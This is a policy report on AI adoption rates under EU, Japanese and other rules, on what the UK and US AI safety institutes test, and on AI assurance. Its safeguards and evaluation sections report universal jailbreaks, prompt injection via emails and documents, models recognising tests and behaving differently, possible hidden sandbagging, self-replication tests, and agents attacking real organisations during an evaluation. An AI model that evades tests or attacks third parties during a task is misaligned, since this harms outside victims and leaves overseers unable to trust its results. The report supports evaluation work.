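Figures for firms are also hard to compare. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). This counts every kind of AI, including image recognition. The average for OECD countries, many of which are also in the EU, was 20.2%. Official business surveys in late 2025 gave roughly 18% for the United States and 23% for Britain, but they include smaller firms, which tend to use AI less. In Singapore, 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms and 62.5% of larger ones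 used AI in 2024.

Surveys with a broader question or larger firms give higher adoption rates, such as the 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found and the 30% or more for larger Chinese manufacturers. In the Japanese government's 2024 survey, adoption was about 90% among both German and American firms. That rate is a poor measure of serious use, but the survey used the same question in both countries and found no gap between them.

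### Very different rates under one law

Comparing EU members is a better way to check whether caution slows adoption, because they share the AI Act and take part in the same survey. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that 48.4% of people in Denmark used generative AI in 2025, 46.6% in Estonia and 46.5% in Malta. The shares were lowest in Romania (17.8%), Italy (19.9%) and Bulgaria (22.5%). AI use among firms also varied widely, at 42% in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy, compared with 20% across the EU.

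The AI Act is the same in Denmark and Romania, so other strong causes must explain the 31-point difference in generative AI use between them. The law could still lower use everywhere. Suppose that 40% of people in the EU would use generative AI without the Act. If the Act reduced use by the same proportion in every country, use without it would be about 59% in Denmark and 22% in Romania, and countries would rank in the same order as they do now.

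In the same survey, 17.2% of people in Turkey and 18.6% in Serbia used generative AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025). Neither country is in the EU or applies the AI Act, yet both are level with the lowest EU members. They are also poorer than most of the EU, so this mainly shows that being outside EU regulation isn't enough to ensure high adoption.

Age makes the biggest difference in Eurostat's results. Among people aged 16 to 24, 64% used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Use also varies with education and income. Euronews (2026) looked at 25 EU countries and found that highly educated people used AI most in all but Ireland, and people in the richest households used it most in 22 of them.

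Income explains less of the difference in generative AI use between countries than within them. Estonia is poorer than Italy, but its rate of use is more than twice as high. Estonians have filed taxes and signed contracts online for many years, so using a chatbot is a smaller change for them. Good fibre coverage alone doesn't lead to wide use. Romania has some of the best coverage in the EU but one of the lowest shares of people with basic digital skills.

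How well models handle the local language explains less of the difference in adoption than it might seem to. Estonians use AI more than Italians, even though developers have far more Italian text to train on. How well people speak English may matter more. English is an official language in Malta, and most Danes speak it well, so people in both countries could comfortably use early models even when those worked poorly in smaller languages.

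Adoption among businesses depends heavily on company size, as the Singaporean figures show. A large company can pay someone to work out how to use AI, while the owner of a six-person workshop has to do it in their spare time. Countries with many small firms, such as Italy, will tend to have low adoption rates regardless of regulation.

Many people in the EU aren't interested in generative AI yet. Among those who hadn't used it, 64% said they didn't need it. Rules could contribute to this by making products less useful, but model developers' documentation duties seem unlikely to put off ordinary people.

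### Light rules and low use in Japan

Japan is evidence against the idea that strict rules are the main obstacle to adoption. It had no general AI law before 2025, and the one it has now carries no fines. Yet in the Japanese government's 2024 survey, only 26.7% of people in Japan had tried generative AI, compared with 59.2% in Germany, where the EU's rules apply. As in Europe, many of those who didn't use AI saw no need for it. Japan also has one of the oldest populations in the world, and if older Japanese people are as reluctant as older Europeans, that alone would lower its rate. Use has since grown a lot, but the rise began before Japan had an AI law.

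China has the strictest controls before launch, yet over half its population uses generative AI. China, Japan and Germany differ in so many other ways that these comparisons don't prove that rules are harmless. But if strictness were the main cause of slow adoption, we would expect countries with stricter rules to rank lower on adoption, at least roughly, and they don't.

### Where European rules do slow things down

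European users have sometimes had to wait for products. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU only in March 2025, after long arguments with data protection regulators. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies.

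These delays came from privacy and competition laws, not the AI Act, and the Omnibus hardly changed those laws. A government would therefore not end such delays by weakening its AI law. The delays probably have little effect on overall use, because people who couldn't get Meta's assistant could use ChatGPT instead. In June 2026, Europeans also lost access to Anthropic's best models for 19 days because of an order from Washington, not European law.

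Compliance costs are a more serious objection. Much of the work of documenting a product is the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so it burdens the smaller company more. EU lawmakers accepted this when they wrote in the Omnibus that the old training duty was an extra burden for smaller enterprises in particular. A start-up may also decide that a product, such as a hiring tool, is too much trouble to build. Nobody counts these abandoned products, and they wouldn't appear in a survey of users.

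In Eurostat surveys, companies that considered AI but didn't adopt it most often cite a lack of expertise, but many also say they are unsure about the legal consequences. That uncertainty comes partly from strict rules and partly from late ones. In early 2026, a bank that wanted to use AI to help decide on loans faced an August deadline, a proposal to move it, and no finished standards. A careful lawyer would have advised the bank to wait. Rules that were just as strict but clear might have slowed it less. The Omnibus settled the deadline, but the standards remain unfinished, so some of this uncertainty will last into 2027.

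The timing of the data and the rules makes it hard to tell whether EU regulation has slowed adoption. Eurostat first asked people about generative AI in 2025, so it has no figure from before the AI Act for comparison. The fines for model developers took effect a year after that survey, and the high-risk duties are still to come. Any effect of regulation on use in 2025 must have come from firms preparing for rules that didn't yet apply, or from older laws.

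A much better test will be possible from December 2027, when the duties start for software that ranks job applicants but not for software that writes advertisements. Often the same company uses both, on the same model. If European firms stop buying the ranking software but keep buying the advertising software, while British firms keep buying both, the rules will be the likely cause. Eurostat would have to start asking firms about the two uses separately now to have a baseline for comparison.

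## What do safety institutes test, and what have they found?

Safety institutes mostly test whether an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, how well its safeguards work, and whether it could escape human control. UK AISI and CAISI have published the most detailed results. Models have improved so quickly that the tests keep becoming too easy for them. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber test the first time the institute used it. Safeguards have improved too, but much less evenly.

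### One evaluation from start to finish

To evaluate a model before release, an institute first needs access, which the developer usually grants under a voluntary agreement. UK AISI normally runs the model through the developer's online interface rather than getting its own copy. It tests a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that the developer may still be changing. In spring 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint with the same name, so the first results were soon out of date. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint did better and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

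UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and how much a model can do without help. It also studies loss of control and effects on society, such as political persuasion. CAISI also tests general abilities, including maths and programming, because part of its job is to compare American models with foreign ones.

The cheapest tasks are questions and puzzles that software can mark. In a longer biology task, a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and other AI models score them out of ten. UK AISI tried some of these procedures in a real laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. In cyber tests, an agent may have to attack a cyber range, a network of computers that the testers built as a target. Other tests involve people. In one study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure as a group with only the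 internet.

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers set it up badly, so testers try to draw out its full ability with better tools, instructions and supporting software. UK AISI spent two weeks doing this with one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. An institute without the time or staff for this work will underestimate what a determined attacker could get the same model to do.

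The scores also need to be compared with human performance. Experts with PhDs or similar experience got 38% on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, so a model that gets 50% is doing well. The institute timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A label like "a two-hour task" is therefore rough, since another expert might be much faster or slower.

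Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, especially any weakness it can fix, but they tell the public less. UK AISI's main report on its first two years of testing names no models or companies and leaves out the details of the most dangerous tests, though its newer cyber reports do name models. CAISI has published long reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it ran on its own servers.

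### Inspect, the shared testing software

UK AISI wrote Inspect, a free program that anyone can use to run evaluations. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a way to score the results. For agents, Inspect includes a simple loop in which the model reasons about what to do, uses a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it finishes or runs out of budget.

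This saves a new institute from building everything itself and makes results easier to reproduce. CAISI used Inspect, the British software, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a study of a Chinese open-weight model. It also rebuilt ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, to run on Inspect. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get towards a working attack when given known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser.

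Testers who use the same software can still get different scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that CAISI's scores on a popular programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. Institutes that want to compare results have to agree on those settings too.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

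UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered more than 30 AI systems. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best result so far. It found rapid progress almost everywhere it looked:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
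| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Well below experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above experts' score |

An apprentice here means someone with about one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

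The report also gives the eight-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. To measure it, the institute estimated how long each task would take a human expert and found the task length at which models succeeded in half of their attempts. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

Models were still bad at combining individual skills to complete longer tasks. In one cyber range with nine stages, they increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. They could often complete simplified tasks for obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A model that succeeds at single tasks 50% of the time would get through four in a row only about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), if each attempt were independent.

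Some findings were reassuring. In an experiment on political questions, people who used a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves. Other studies have found worse effects, so the institute treats the question as open.

### The 2026 results

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Part of the change may be due to the choice of starting date, because the earlier trend included the slower progress of 2023. But METR, a non-profit research group, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which makes the faster pace more believable.

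Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with an 80% success rate, the standard the institute used for these estimates. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours. The new models failed so rarely that the institute could no longer tell where their limits were.

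The institute had to rely more on cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and the newer checkpoint did so in six of ten attempts. The network had known weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the institute set out to build a harder range.

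The result was Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the part of the network that held the research in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

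The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Most companies would have to pay more than $168 for two days of a skilled security tester's work.

The test had one serious flaw, a configuration error that gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to reach by themselves, though they still had no passwords. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network but weak evidence of whether they can get in. It also had no security team to notice them, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards were off too, so a member of the public couldn't simply ask ChatGPT to do the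 same.

Even with those advantages, the models had to do original security research to succeed, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks by themselves. The NCSC now recommends that organisations review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

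### What the institutes have found about safeguards

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. But some had become much harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

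Protection varied a lot between companies and subjects, and was often weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and the institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The main difference was how much effort a company had put into its defences, so a government can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected.

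CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that required it to develop an attack on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could trick it into following an attacker's instructions hidden in an email, calendar entry or document. That result is useful to a company that wants an agent to manage its inbox. As with any open-weight model, though, someone who runs their own copy can remove the safeguards.

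Testing has led developers to change their products. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate its user on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day of receiving the report. This shows what an institute can do without legal powers when it finds a specific fault that the company has good reason to fix.

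Broader improvements are harder to trace to any one tester. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell by about four fifths, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. The company's safety overview describes internal and external testing, followed by fixes and checks that old jailbreaks no longer work.

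### How far behind are open-weight models?

Both institutes measure how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. This delay gives defenders time to fix their software before anyone can download an equally capable model, which nobody can then monitor or withdraw.

CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

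p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the models on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times better odds of success. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI found that GPT-5, an American model released about eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro, was at the same level.

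UK AISI's method is simpler. It gives open and closed models the same cyber tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar result and counts the months between their release dates. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. The individual results show why the estimates differ:

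| Model | Tester | Test | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Tests it chose itself | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
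| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's figure of eight months covers five subjects, while UK AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only cyber, so the two don't really conflict. When both institutes tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, they matched it to the same model.

The gap between open and closed models tends to be larger on longer tasks. Open models may be nearly as good at each step but worse at following a long plan through. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best cyber model of its time. So for that model and that kind of task, the gap was longer than the British headline figure suggests.

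Results also depend on who chooses the tests. Developers can train for well-known public tests and prefer to report the ones they do well on. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek couldn't have seen, so its figure of eight months is more convincing than DeepSeek's figure of two.

All these estimates describe how quickly open models matched older closed ones, before the big jump of April 2026. A joint test in July gave a first indication of the lag since then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. A defender should probably worry about the single success, since an attacker can run the model again.

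The NCSC assumes that open models lag by four to six months and expects some to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. These models may also be cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro made the least progress.

### What an evaluation can miss

Testers have little time. The American review allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model, but Zero Energy took five months to build. An institute therefore has to guess what the next model will be able to do and prepare a hard enough test in advance. The short window also leaves less time to draw out the model's full ability. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 results within a week of its launch and could run only some of their usual cyber tests.

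A model may also notice that it is being tested. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. It found none, but in a few cases a model recognised the test and behaved differently. The search relied on what models wrote, including their reasoning, so it could have missed a model that hid its intentions. The institute also found in experiments that deliberate underperformance is harder to detect on more complicated tasks, the kind that matter most for agents.

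The tasks can overstate or understate the real danger. A success in a network with no staff overstates it, because staff at a real company might spot the intruder. But the tests can also understate it, because UK AISI limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, while a criminal can spend as much as an attack is worth.

Making tests more realistic has its own risks. In August, Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that agents with internet access had attacked real people and organisations during a UK AISI cyber evaluation. The institute stopped its most dangerous cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering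 how it designs the tests. It ran the Zero Energy test with the internet off. That was the responsible choice, but real attackers can look things up, so the test may have understated what the models could do.

Even with a perfect test, a government couldn't decide whether to accept a model's release from the results alone. Suppose a model can complete a 20-hour cyberattack in six of ten attempts. Releasing it to a few hundred security teams might make hospitals safer, but giving everyone a copy might put them at greater risk. The decision also depends on the safeguards, how quickly hospitals can fix their software, what rival models already offer, and how much risk the public should bear for the benefits. UK AISI and CAISI can provide evidence on some of these, but neither has published a score above which a company shouldn't release a model.

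## Do safety institutes help businesses and public bodies deploy AI?

Safety institutes help a little, but less directly than ministers suggest. A hospital or bank needs to know whether its own AI system works, while the institutes mostly test the underlying models. J-AISI and CAISI also write guides and standards for organisations that use AI. In Singapore and Britain, other public bodies do much of this work. There is little evidence so far that any of it has increased adoption.

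### Does testing build trust, and does trust increase use?

The ministers claim that safety work helps AI spread because testing makes people trust AI, and people who trust AI use it more. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI assurance, meaning the testing, auditing and certification that show whether an AI system meets stated requirements. In the US, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* similarly says that adoption of agents could suffer if people lack confidence in their reliability.

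Testing builds trust only if people hear about the test, believe the tester and care about what the test covered. The UK government notes that the public cares as much about who checks a product as about how they check it, which is a point in favour of a public institute. But UK AISI's main report named no models, so buyers couldn't use it to choose one. Testing can also lower trust, sometimes rightly. A hospital manager who read that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest cyber test would have good reason to be more nervous about AI.

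Ordinary people's use of AI seems to depend only weakly on their trust in it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out, trust had fallen while use had grown. China had the second-highest level of distrust in the nine-country comparison that Koiwai cites, yet more than half its people use generative AI. People will ask a chatbot they don't fully trust for a recipe because a mistake would do little harm.

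Trust probably matters more to organisations, which have to answer for what their software does. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), investors now ask for evidence of assurance, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and some buyers write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade association whose members include assurance firms, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand. Still, one would expect a hospital to ask for an independent check before it uses AI in prescribing.

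### What a model test leaves out

Testing a model can't establish whether a hospital's application built on it is safe. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons. The first is context, because a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk can. The second is complexity, because an application connects the model to existing records and software, any of which can fail.

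Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge letter for the family doctor. UK AISI has tested the underlying model for help with weapons and cyberattacks and found its safeguards strong. The hospital still has to check several things:

- Does the draft leave out an allergy or invent a dose? Doctors would need to compare drafts with a few hundred old cases.
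- Does the assistant open the right file? Given another patient's record, a perfect model will write a fluent and dangerous letter.
- Who can see what? A receptionist shouldn't be able to get at psychiatric notes by asking the assistant about them.
- Can somebody hide instructions in a referral letter? A model may resist this in an institute's test and still fall for it once it can open files and send email.
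- Does it work as well for children, or for people with rare diseases?
- Do doctors still read the drafts after fifty good ones in a row?
- What happens when the supplier changes something? The new classifier on Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests than the old one, and a hospital would want to repeat its tests after a change like that.
- How does the ward discharge patients when the assistant is down?

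Small failures at each step add up. If the software finds the right record 99% of the time and the model then avoids serious errors 98% of the time, about 97% of discharge letters are sound (0.99 × 0.98). A hospital that discharges 200 patients a day would get about six bad drafts a day, and if doctors catch two-thirds of them, two bad letters would still go out. Testing the model alone would not show how well the record system or the doctors perform.

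The hospital's own test also has to be fairly large. If a test on 300 old cases finds no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean two bad drafts a day.

A bank that uses AI to sort loan applications needs to know whether the system treats similar applicants alike. UK AISI is unlikely to help much with that, since bias is no longer part of its remit.

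### Guides and sector projects in Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) helps deployers more than its size would suggest. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes two main guides. One lists what to evaluate in an AI system, and the other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. In March 2025 the institute added detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype, so a company can follow a worked example.

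Companies still needed specialist knowledge to turn the guides into test questions and data, so in September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool with both, which companies can adapt to their own systems. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements. The institute has since published guides to responding to AI incidents, managing data quality and appointing a chief AI officer. The chief AI officer guide includes advice on buying AI and training staff.

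J-AISI's sector projects are the most relevant to the hospital's problem. More than 30 organisations take part in four groups, on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). Each group picks real uses of AI and tries out evaluations on them. J-AISI also plans guides and benchmarks for particular industries, which should be more useful to a hospital than general advice.

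J-AISI does all this with about 30 people, some of them part-time. The cabinet has promised to double its staff to about 60, which would be less than a third of UK AISI's. The institute also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose partners have different information systems and rules, which makes it slow to respond.

There may also be too many guides. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists two sets of private-sector guidelines on generative AI in healthcare alone, besides government guidance on medical data. A clinic with three doctors can't pay somebody to read them all, as a large hospital can. The institute acknowledges part of this problem, noting that users find advice on using AI that includes safety easier to follow than advice that only goes deeper into safety.

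### American standards for agents and federal buyers

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. The protocols address incompatibility, which can prevent adoption even when an agent is safe and people trust it. For example, a clinic can't use an agent to book appointments if the agent can't connect to its appointment system.

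Some of the most concrete advice has come from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. On 27 October its staff published ten principles for managing agents' identities, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal and temporary, people should intervene when the risks are higher, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter.

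Under these principles, the discharge assistant would log in with its own credentials instead of a doctor's. It would have access only to the records of patients leaving that day, and that access would end in the evening. NIST admits that current standards and technology can't fully meet every principle. An earlier paper from the same project drew more than 600 responses.

CAISI also helps the government buy AI. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). The GSA handles purchasing for federal agencies and runs USAi, a platform where their staff can try and adopt generative AI. CAISI is to help the GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. They will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that agencies should get tools to measure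 how systems perform after deployment.

This arrangement is promising because one good method can serve many agencies and cover the whole task, not just the model. Each agency will still have to do some of its own testing, because a system that summarises tax guidance well may summarise medical notes poorly.

On the day it launched the agent initiative, CAISI also invited organisations in healthcare, finance and education to explain what stops them from adopting AI. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* asked for examples of both failed and successful projects. Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, said in May that adopters need to be able to work out "which is best for my use cases", according to GovCIO's *As agentic AI emerges, NIST rethinks how standards keep up*. CAISI was right to ask what stops adoption, but governments should perhaps have asked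 before deciding that trust was the main obstacle.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore tried the most direct approach. In February 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI, across ten industries. More than 100 people took part, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

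Strict rules made the exercise realistic. Each application had to use at least one large language model or a model that handles several kinds of media, and had to be in use or being prepared for use. An outside firm had to test how the whole application performed rather than review the company's paperwork.

The organisers published the results on 29 May 2025. One main finding, TechNode Global reports, was that the risks depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. Testers therefore found it hard to narrow down what to test, and the organisers recommended involving subject experts from start to finish. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* similarly reports that testers needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

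For the discharge letters, that means a doctor has to decide which omissions are dangerous. A tester who knows only software might count a missing middle name as equal to a missing penicillin allergy.

These lessons are convincing but expensive to follow, because they require experts' time. A small firm can't hire a specialist tester and a doctor for every tool it buys. The organisers turned the lessons into a voluntary starter kit for testing, which should help such firms with the simpler checks. The 17 organisations had agreed to let outsiders test their systems, so they were probably more careful than most.

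### Britain's market for AI assurance

Britain wants private firms to do most of this checking. In the September 2025 roadmap, ministers counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed around 12,500 people. They thought this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to AI adoption.

The assurance market would have to grow by about 30% a year for eleven years to reach £18.8 billion. The forecast is also somewhat circular, because assurance is supposed to increase adoption, but the market will grow that much only if adoption increases.

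The roadmap is more persuasive about the market's problems. Customers can't easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms struggle to find people who understand AI, law and standards. They often can't get the information they need because the companies they check want to protect trade secrets or don't know what is safe to share.

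Ministers considered three remedies: certifying the people who do the checks, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. They decided to start with people because the technical standards for the other two were too immature. In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, began work on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assurers need and a map of the information they require. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products, so even if everything goes to plan, the hospital will get a better-qualified inspector but no certification label on the assistant.

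The roadmap also set up the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to pay for new ways of checking highly capable AI. In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists the contract as a direct award that runs from April 2026 to March 2030.

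If all £10.5 million comes from the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else, although ministers had promised to open the fund for applications in spring 2026. There is a decent case for this spending, because assurance firms can't compare results until someone works out how to measure qualities like reliability consistently, and no single firm has much reason to pay for that work. But £10.5 million over four years is about £2.6 million a year, which is not much to cover hospitals, banks and factories.

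### Should UK AISI support this market?

The roadmap gave UK AISI only a small role, because the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI rather than on every product that uses it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argued in November that the institute should do more. One of their reasons is that it briefly lost early access to American models, which showed that it can't rely on pre-deployment testing alone.

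One proposal is to make Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, the standard tool for assurance firms as well as governments. New firms would then spend less on building their own tools. UK AISI would also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical services such as power and water. Some of these services may need a British assurer. The national accreditation service could certify the firms that qualify, giving public bodies a list of suppliers to choose from.

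The main objection to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal is that it could overstretch the institute's technical staff. They call these staff the institute's most critical asset and themselves warn against overstretching them, for example by having the institute lead the public sector's use of AI. A researcher who spends a month on requirements for testing a water company's chatbot can't spend that month building the next cyber range, and models have been outgrowing cyber ranges quickly.

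The Inspect proposal seems worth doing, since the software already exists and the institute needs it anyway. Procurement requirements suit the institute less well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that no other public body is better placed to support the market, but NPL now has a contract to develop assurance methods, and UK AISI has no comparable experience of hospitals or water companies. The institute could advise NPL on security and leave the rest to it. The need is also less urgent than the article suggests, because it dates the market forecast of nearly £20 billion to 2030, five years earlier than the roadmap does. Reaching that figure by 2030 would require growth of more than 60% a year.

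### What holds organisations back

Safety worries compete with more ordinary reasons for not using AI:

| Obstacle | Evidence | What an institute can do |
|---|---|---|
| No clear use | 64% of non-users in the EU, and about 40% in Japan, saw no need for it | Very little |
| Lack of skills | The most common reason among EU firms that considered AI but didn't adopt it | Publish guides and free tools |
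| Unclear law | A reason for many of the same firms | Help write standards, but only lawmakers and regulators can settle the law |
| Cost | Many firms avoided one kind of cybersecurity certification because it was slow and expensive | Share testing tools and methods |
| Fear of errors or leaks | Regulated industries increasingly ask for independent checks, according to techUK | Develop tests that a deployer can run |

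We can't rank the obstacles precisely from this table, because the figures in the first row describe people rather than firms, and the evidence on cost is about certification, not AI itself. But lack of need and lack of skills appear consistently, and neither is a worry about safety.

Safety probably affects how far an organisation extends its use of AI more than whether it starts using it. A hospital may let staff draft emails with AI after an afternoon's discussion, but hesitate for two years over letting it write discharge letters. Surveys that count users would record the hospital as an adopter either way. If safety institutes help adoption, they most likely do so in these riskier uses.

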